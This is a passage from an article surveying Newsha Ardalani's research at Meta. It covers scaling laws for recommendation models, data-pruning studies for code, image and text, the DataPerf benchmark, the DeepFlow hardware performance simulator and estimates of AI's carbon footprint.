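DLRM stopped improving at 31 billion FLOPs per example. The second-smallest Wukong model beat it with a twenty-fifth of the compute, and Wukong's loss fell by about another 0.1% with every fourfold increase in compute. Zhang and colleagues kept the embedding tables at 627 billion parameters, so all the gains came from the other layers. Their result is compatible with Ardalani's finding that larger tables help little. All the Wukong models were still improving at the end of the 146 billion examples, and the larger ones improved faster, so the benefit of a larger Wukong model grew with more data.

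Zhai and colleagues changed the task to sequence prediction. They listed each user's items and actions in order, such as a video watched to the end or a post skipped, and trained a model to predict what comes next, as a language model predicts the next word. They built these models, which they called generative recommenders, from a modified transformer, HSTU. The quality of their DLRMs levelled off at about 200 billion parameters, while the generative recommenders scaled to 1.5 trillion. With little compute, a DLRM could still do better because it used features that engineers had designed by hand.

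The new ranking model reduced normalized entropy by 2.7% on the main engagement measure and 2.5% on the main consumption measure, compared with a production DLRM that hundreds of people had refined over several years. In A/B tests, the measures themselves rose by 12.4% and 4.4%. Both reductions exceed the 2% maximum implied by Ardalani's floor. The data and tasks were different, so this is not a direct test, but it suggests that the floor was due to the architecture rather than to a limit on how predictable users are.

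Both teams confirmed that DLRM saturates, so her central measurement has held up well. The hardware advice, meant for a planning period of three to five years, became outdated sooner. In less than two years, Meta was deploying a model that needed 285 times the computation of its predecessor.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have sometimes cited only part of the 2022 result. *FuXi-α* (2025), for example, cites it for the finding that adding parameters outside the embedding tables brings minimal gains, but the 2022 study found the same for adding parameters to the tables themselves.

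Work on compression suggests that the tables were larger than they needed to be. Supercomputing System AI Lab replaced large tables in Wukong with much smaller ones whose rows combine to represent many categories. This made the model 28 times smaller but slightly less accurate. Keeping separate full-precision rows for the most common categories recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The lab then used some of the saved memory for the other layers and matched the original accuracy with a sixteenth of the memory. Quality still improved with scale almost as fast as in the original Wukong, with a coefficient of 0.46 compared with 0.48.

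At Meta, the sequence approach spread to advertising. Xiong and colleagues enlarged a transformer that reads a user's past actions. In the part that ranks ads live, ten times the compute lowered normalized entropy by about 0.24% when used for longer histories, 0.11% for more layers and 0.09% for wider layers. More layers helped much less when the model was too narrow, which supports the worry about enlarging one part at a time.

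They also added descriptions of each item's content, produced by language and image models. Going from one layer to four lowered the loss by 0.07 percentage points without these descriptions and by 0.12 with them. Xiong and colleagues call such content a prerequisite for scaling. Their numbers suggest only that it helps, since the 0.07-point gain without it is still more than three times what they consider significant. Longer histories and richer descriptions both put more information into each example, which is close to Ardalani's third suggestion for getting around data retention. Longer histories, however, also require keeping data for longer.

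Live ranking has to finish within milliseconds, so Xiong and colleagues moved most of the computation to a larger model that runs in the background. After important events such as a purchase, it updates a stored summary of the user, which the live model reads. About half of the background model's improvement carried over to the live one. The system lowered normalized entropy by 0.25% and raised conversions, such as purchases after seeing an ad, by 4.3% on Facebook's main feed and short videos. Meta wrote in an August 2026 engineering post that the scaling law for these models "shows no signs of saturation".

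Neither this law nor the one for generative recommenders shows where the new floor is. Both teams call their laws power laws, but the formulas they fitted are straight lines against the logarithm of compute and have no constant for a floor. Such a line can't continue forever, because the loss would eventually become negative.

It is also unclear whether the new architectures have changed the exponent. Ding, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, redesigned HSTU so that the compute needed to read a history grows in proportion to its length instead of its square. They report 5.3 times the scaling efficiency in training and 21.4 times in use. They define scaling efficiency as the slope of performance against compute, which gets steeper whenever a model needs less compute for the same quality, even if the exponent stays the same.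 The redesign still had a clear practical benefit. Meta deployed an 18-layer version that reads 16,000 past actions, and consumption and engagement rose by 4% to 8%.

The advice to put data first has some support outside DLRM. The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) covers recommendation models built on a pretrained model. Its fitted curves imply that data should grow faster than parameters as the compute budget increases, whereas DeepMind had recommended growing both at about the same rate for text. But the comparison is uncertain because the fit can't fully separate the effect of pretraining from that of the new data.

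*Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) argues that recommendation does not yet have scaling laws like those for language models, and attributes this to the data rather than the architecture. It claims that raw logs of user behaviour are so flawed that even the most advanced models would struggle to scale predictably on them. This is hard to accept as a general claim, because Wukong and the generative recommenders both improved steadily on data from real users.

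Researchers now use scaling laws to make experiments more efficient, as the Baidu group had proposed. *Predictable Scaling* (2026), which cites Ardalani's study, uses them to explore possible models. In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026), researchers tested more than 40 changes to the training algorithm, the model or the data while enlarging the model and its training set together. Whether a change helped or hurt, the loss closely followed a power law, though the coefficients differed.

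## Meta, 2021 to 2026: training data, system design and her current role

Ardalani's 2022 study had suggested that better-chosen data might improve recommendation models more than better architectures would. Over the next two years she co-wrote several papers on choosing data, mostly for language and image models. They mainly cover data pruning, which means removing examples from a training set so that a model learns as well or better from less data. She also continued her hardware research, in which she increasingly considered energy use and carbon emissions.

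### How pruning could beat a power law

In 2022 Ben Sorscher, Ari Morcos and colleagues argued in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that a developer who picks the right examples can escape the diminishing returns of a power law. Ardalani was not an author, but Morcos later wrote two papers with her. One of them, by Yang, Singh and colleagues (2023), *Decoding Data Quality via Synthetic Corruptions*, summarises the theory's three predictions:

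- With plenty of data, keeping the hardest examples works better than keeping a random sample.
- If the developer always keeps the same fraction, the error still follows a power law.
- If the developer prunes more heavily as the supply of data grows, the error can fall faster than a power law.

Suppose a developer keeps the hardest half of 2 million examples, then the hardest fifth of 10 million, then the hardest tenth of 40 million. The training set doubles twice, from 1 million to 2 million to 4 million, and the selection also gets stricter, so each doubling can reduce the error by a larger percentage than the one before.

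Sorscher and colleagues measured difficulty without human labels. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that place each example as a point in space, with similar examples close together. An algorithm then groups the points into clusters. Examples near the centre of a cluster are typical and count as easy, while those far from it count as hard.

In 2017 the Baidu group asked whether filtering data could make the learning curve steeper. Ardalani's pruning papers test a more modest claim, that removing the worst part of a dataset improves the model. They don't measure how the curve's exponent changes, so they don't answer the 2017 question.

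### Damaging good code to find bad code

Ardalani is the last of the ten authors of *Decoding Data Quality*, after Carole-Jean Wu and Morcos. Most of them did the work at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, and Morcos had moved to the company DatologyAI by the time the paper came out. The group wanted to remove low-quality programs from a collection of code. Since it is hard to describe everything that can be wrong with a program, they made bad code themselves and looked for real code that resembled it:

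1. They took 12.6 million Python files from the Stack, a public collection of code from GitHub. A model trained on code turned each file into a point, and an algorithm grouped the points into 100 clusters.
2. They damaged copies of the files in four ways. Deleting closing brackets or renaming a variable in only some places usually stops a program from running. Reversing a condition, so that "equal" becomes "not equal", or shifting a position in a list by one usually leaves a program that runs but gives wrong results.
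3. They compared each damaged copy with its original. The damaged copies tended to lie in smaller clusters or further from a cluster's centre.
4. They removed the 20% of real files that best fitted this pattern. About four fifths of these came from the smallest clusters, and the rest were the files furthest from a centre.

The method is much better at detecting broken syntax than faulty logic. Renaming variables moved 89% of the files to a different cluster and deleting brackets moved 77%, but shifting positions moved only 23% and reversing conditions 2%.

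The group then continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on each version of the dataset. They tested each resulting model on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, and counted how many tasks it solved on the first attempt.

| Files removed | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 33.4% |
| Random 20% | 24.0% | 31.9% |
| Easiest examples, following Sorscher and colleagues | 23.8% | 32.2% |
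| Near-duplicates in meaning | 20.7% | 32.4% |
| Smallest clusters | 23.2% | 35.0% |
| Furthest from the centre | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| Combination of the last two | 28.0% | 33.0% |

The combined method scored 3 percentage points higher on HumanEval than no pruning and 0.4 points lower on MBPP. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so the gain amounts to five more solved tasks. Yang and colleagues also chose to take 80% of the removed files from small clusters because that share did best on these benchmarks. With 70%, the HumanEval score was 23.8%, worse than without pruning. Part of the gain is therefore probably luck. It is more encouraging that the combined method did better than random pruning on both benchmarks with the same number of files.

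Sorscher and colleagues' theory favours keeping the files furthest from the centre because they are hard, but Yang and colleagues remove them because they look damaged. Removing the distant files worked better on HumanEval, while removing the typical ones worked better on MBPP. Distance from the centre doesn't show whether an unusual file is valuable or worthless.

### Pruning images and text

In *Sieve* (2023), Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues tried to separate hard examples from bad ones in web collections of images paired with text. Ardalani is the fifth of seven authors, and Morcos is the last. Developers often prune such collections with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. But CLIP learned from similar web data and picked up its errors. It gave a score of 0.30 to a photo of a living room paired with text about places to stay in a New Zealand town, and only 0.23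 to a photo of an indoor pool paired with an accurate description.

The group instead used a model trained on cleaner data to write several captions for each image. A small language model compared these captions with the original text, and each pair's score came from the closest match. On a collection of 128 million pairs, combining this score with CLIP's raised the average result on 38 tasks by 2.6 percentage points over using CLIP's score alone. On a collection ten times as large, the gain was 1.7 points.

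Ardalani was third of eleven authors on *Text Quality-Based Pruning for Efficient Training of Language Models* (Sharma, Padthe and colleagues, 2024), which scores ordinary text using 14 simple tests, such as whether a line repeats words too often. A test counted for more if an existing language model predicted the lines that passed it better. Removing the lowest-scoring 40% of a web dataset raised average accuracy on 14 language tasks by 0.9 percentage points.

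The models were small, mostly with 125 to 160 million parameters. Their task accuracy rose, but they became slightly worse at predicting held-out text from the same dataset. That text had not been pruned, so it still contained the kind of writing the models no longer saw in training. This complicates the use of scaling laws to judge pruning, because such laws usually predict loss, and loss alone would have made this pruning look harmful.

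### DataPerf: a contest between datasets

Most machine learning benchmarks fix the data and compare models. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) instead fixed the model and its training settings, so that participants could improve their scores only by improving the data. Ardalani is 36th of the 45 authors, who also include Wu and Gregory Diamos, her co-author at Baidu.

An earlier contest had shown that the idea could work. By improving a set of images of Roman numerals, participants raised a fixed model's accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, compared with 90.2% for humans. DataPerf began with five benchmarks: selecting training data for speech, selecting it for images, finding errors in data, buying data, and writing prompts for image generators. In the speech benchmark, participants choose at most 25 or 60 recordings from a large, error-filled collection. The server trains fixed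 models to recognise five words in each of three languages and scores them on recordings that participants have agreed not to inspect.

By 2023 the suite was running on Dynabench, an open online platform. MLCommons, a nonprofit with more than 50 member companies and academics, had committed to maintaining it and keeping the leaderboards open after each contest ended.

### DeepFlow: the speed of hardware that does not exist

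*DeepFlow* (Ardalani, Pal and Gupta, 2022) presents a tool that predicts how fast a system of many chips would train a model, even if nobody has built the chips. Ardalani was the first author, and her co-authors, Saptadeep Pal and Puneet Gupta, were at the University of California, Los Angeles. She was at Meta when the paper came out but had done most of the work at Baidu. Her doctoral project, XAPP, also predicted speed on other hardware, but it first needed measurements from the target GPU, while DeepFlow uses a description of the hardware.

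The three researchers wanted to address the low utilisation of large AI systems, which often use only 5% to 20% of their computing power. They attributed this partly to the way different organisations design the chips, networks and training software separately. DeepFlow models all of them together, in four steps:

1. **Design the chip.** The user supplies limits on area and power, along with properties of the manufacturing technology such as the energy per FLOP. The tool calculates how many cores fit. If they would draw too much power, it lowers their voltage and frequency, and if the voltage can't go any lower, it removes cores. For example, 100 cores that can each do 1 trillion FLOPs per second would together do 80 trillion at 80% of their normal frequency. The tool sizes the memory and network links in a similar way.
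2. **Divide the work.** Chips can hold copies of the model and process different examples, hold different layers, or share a single matrix multiplication. The tool applies the chosen combination and tries to place parts that exchange data close together.
3. **Time each operation.** The tool compares the time for the arithmetic with the time for moving data at each level of memory, and takes the longest.
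4. **Add up the times.** A simulation follows the order of the operations, including communication between chips, to get the time for one training step.

The third step extends the calculation in the 2019 Baidu paper, which compared computation with a single level of memory traffic. If an operation needs $F$ FLOPs on a chip that does $C$ per second, and moves $B_i$ bytes through memory level $i$ at $W_i$ bytes per second, it takes

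$$t = \max\left(\frac{F}{C}, \frac{B_1}{W_1}, \frac{B_2}{W_2}, \dots\right)$$

Suppose an operation needs 100 trillion FLOPs, which the 80-trillion chip can compute in 1.25 seconds. If the operation also moves 3 terabytes from main memory at 2 terabytes per second, the transfer takes 1.5 seconds, so memory bandwidth limits the speed and extra cores would not help. The amount of data moved depends on how the software divides large matrices into blocks, so the tool tries many ways of dividing them.

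A search program can then look for a better chip design. It changes how area, power and space along the chip's edge are divided among the cores, memory and network, then repeats the prediction. It does this for up to 100 rounds from each of ten starting points.

The researchers compared the predictions with measurements on Nvidia GPUs. For matrix multiplications, the average error was 8.9% on a single P4 GPU and between 6% and 18% on one to eight V100s. For a complete language model on a V100, the error was 16%. The tool was less accurate on very small operations, where software delays make up much of the running time.

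They then modelled a large language model on 512 hypothetical nodes, each with an accelerator chip and its memory. Dividing the work better roughly doubled the speed without changing the technology. Moving from 12-nanometre to 7-nanometre manufacturing also helped, but shrinking circuits below 3 nanometres brought almost no further gain, and faster networks became much more valuable. Combining several nodes in one package raised performance by at most about 32%, and going beyond four nodes added little. They concluded that very large packages and wafer-scale systems, which use a whole silicon wafer, might not be worth the investment for large language models.

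That conclusion is based on a two-layer LSTM, not a transformer, and the researchers cautioned that a very different neural network could change the results. The extrapolation from eight measured GPUs to 512 future nodes is also large.

### The carbon cost of AI

*Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2021) estimated the carbon footprint of AI at Meta. Ardalani is the fifth of its 25 authors. The paper counted operational carbon, the emissions from the electricity that computers use, and embodied carbon, the emissions from making the computers. It estimated that the footprint of Meta's large machine learning tasks was about 70% operational and 30% embodied, based on the local electricity mix. With carbon-free electricity, manufacturing would be the larger source of emissions.

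The embodied carbon figure is rough because manufacturers had published little about emissions from making AI hardware. Wu and colleagues therefore assumed that a GPU training system had about the same manufacturing footprint as an Apple computer with a 28-core processor and two graphics cards.

Their figures also give some context for Ardalani's 2022 advice to put data before parameters. From 2019 to 2021, Meta's recommendation models grew 20-fold, while the training data for two major uses only about doubled. But more data takes more energy to store and process. These tasks accounted for 31% of one recommendation model's energy use, compared with 29% for experiments and training and 40% for making predictions. Pruning could reduce some of this energy use.

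Efficiency improvements cut the power Meta needed for its existing AI work by an average of 20% every six months, but the company's total electricity demand kept rising as it found new uses for AI.

In *Carbon Aware Transformers Through Joint Model-Hardware Optimization*, Wang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) made the carbon emitted by both making and running a chip a design target. They started with a CLIP model and a template for a small chip that could run it on a device such as a phone. A search program removed parts of the model and changed the chip, then estimated accuracy, speed and carbon for each combination. The carbon estimate covered making the chip and running it for three years, assuming one prediction per second and California's electricity.

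Designs optimised for carbon had smaller chips and produced 24% less carbon than equally accurate designs optimised for speed, but took 2.4 times as long per prediction. Designs optimised for energy produced 19% less carbon without losing speed.

The best-known comparison in the paper is with TinyCLIP, an existing family of small models. One of the new models matched a TinyCLIP model's average accuracy of 45.0% with 17% less carbon. According to the abstract, speed stayed the same too, but in the detailed results a prediction takes 12.0 milliseconds instead of 9.4. The saving is about 80 grams of carbon dioxide per chip over three years, which would be about 80,000 tonnes for a billion phones. These figures are estimates for simulated chips and exclude emissions from training the models.

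### Current role

Ardalani's biography for a tutorial on DeepFlow, *A Technology/Architecture/Algorithm Co-design Framework for Distributed Training* (2021), describes her as a research scientist at FAIR. The May 2025 version of the carbon paper lists her second of nine authors and still gives her affiliation as FAIR at Meta, her latest documented position. Meta's page for the version at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, lists her sixth, without a separate affiliation. There is no sign that she has moved, but also no confirmation that she still worked at Meta in 2026.

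Ardalani has no known talks, interviews or signed statements on AI risk, safety or governance.
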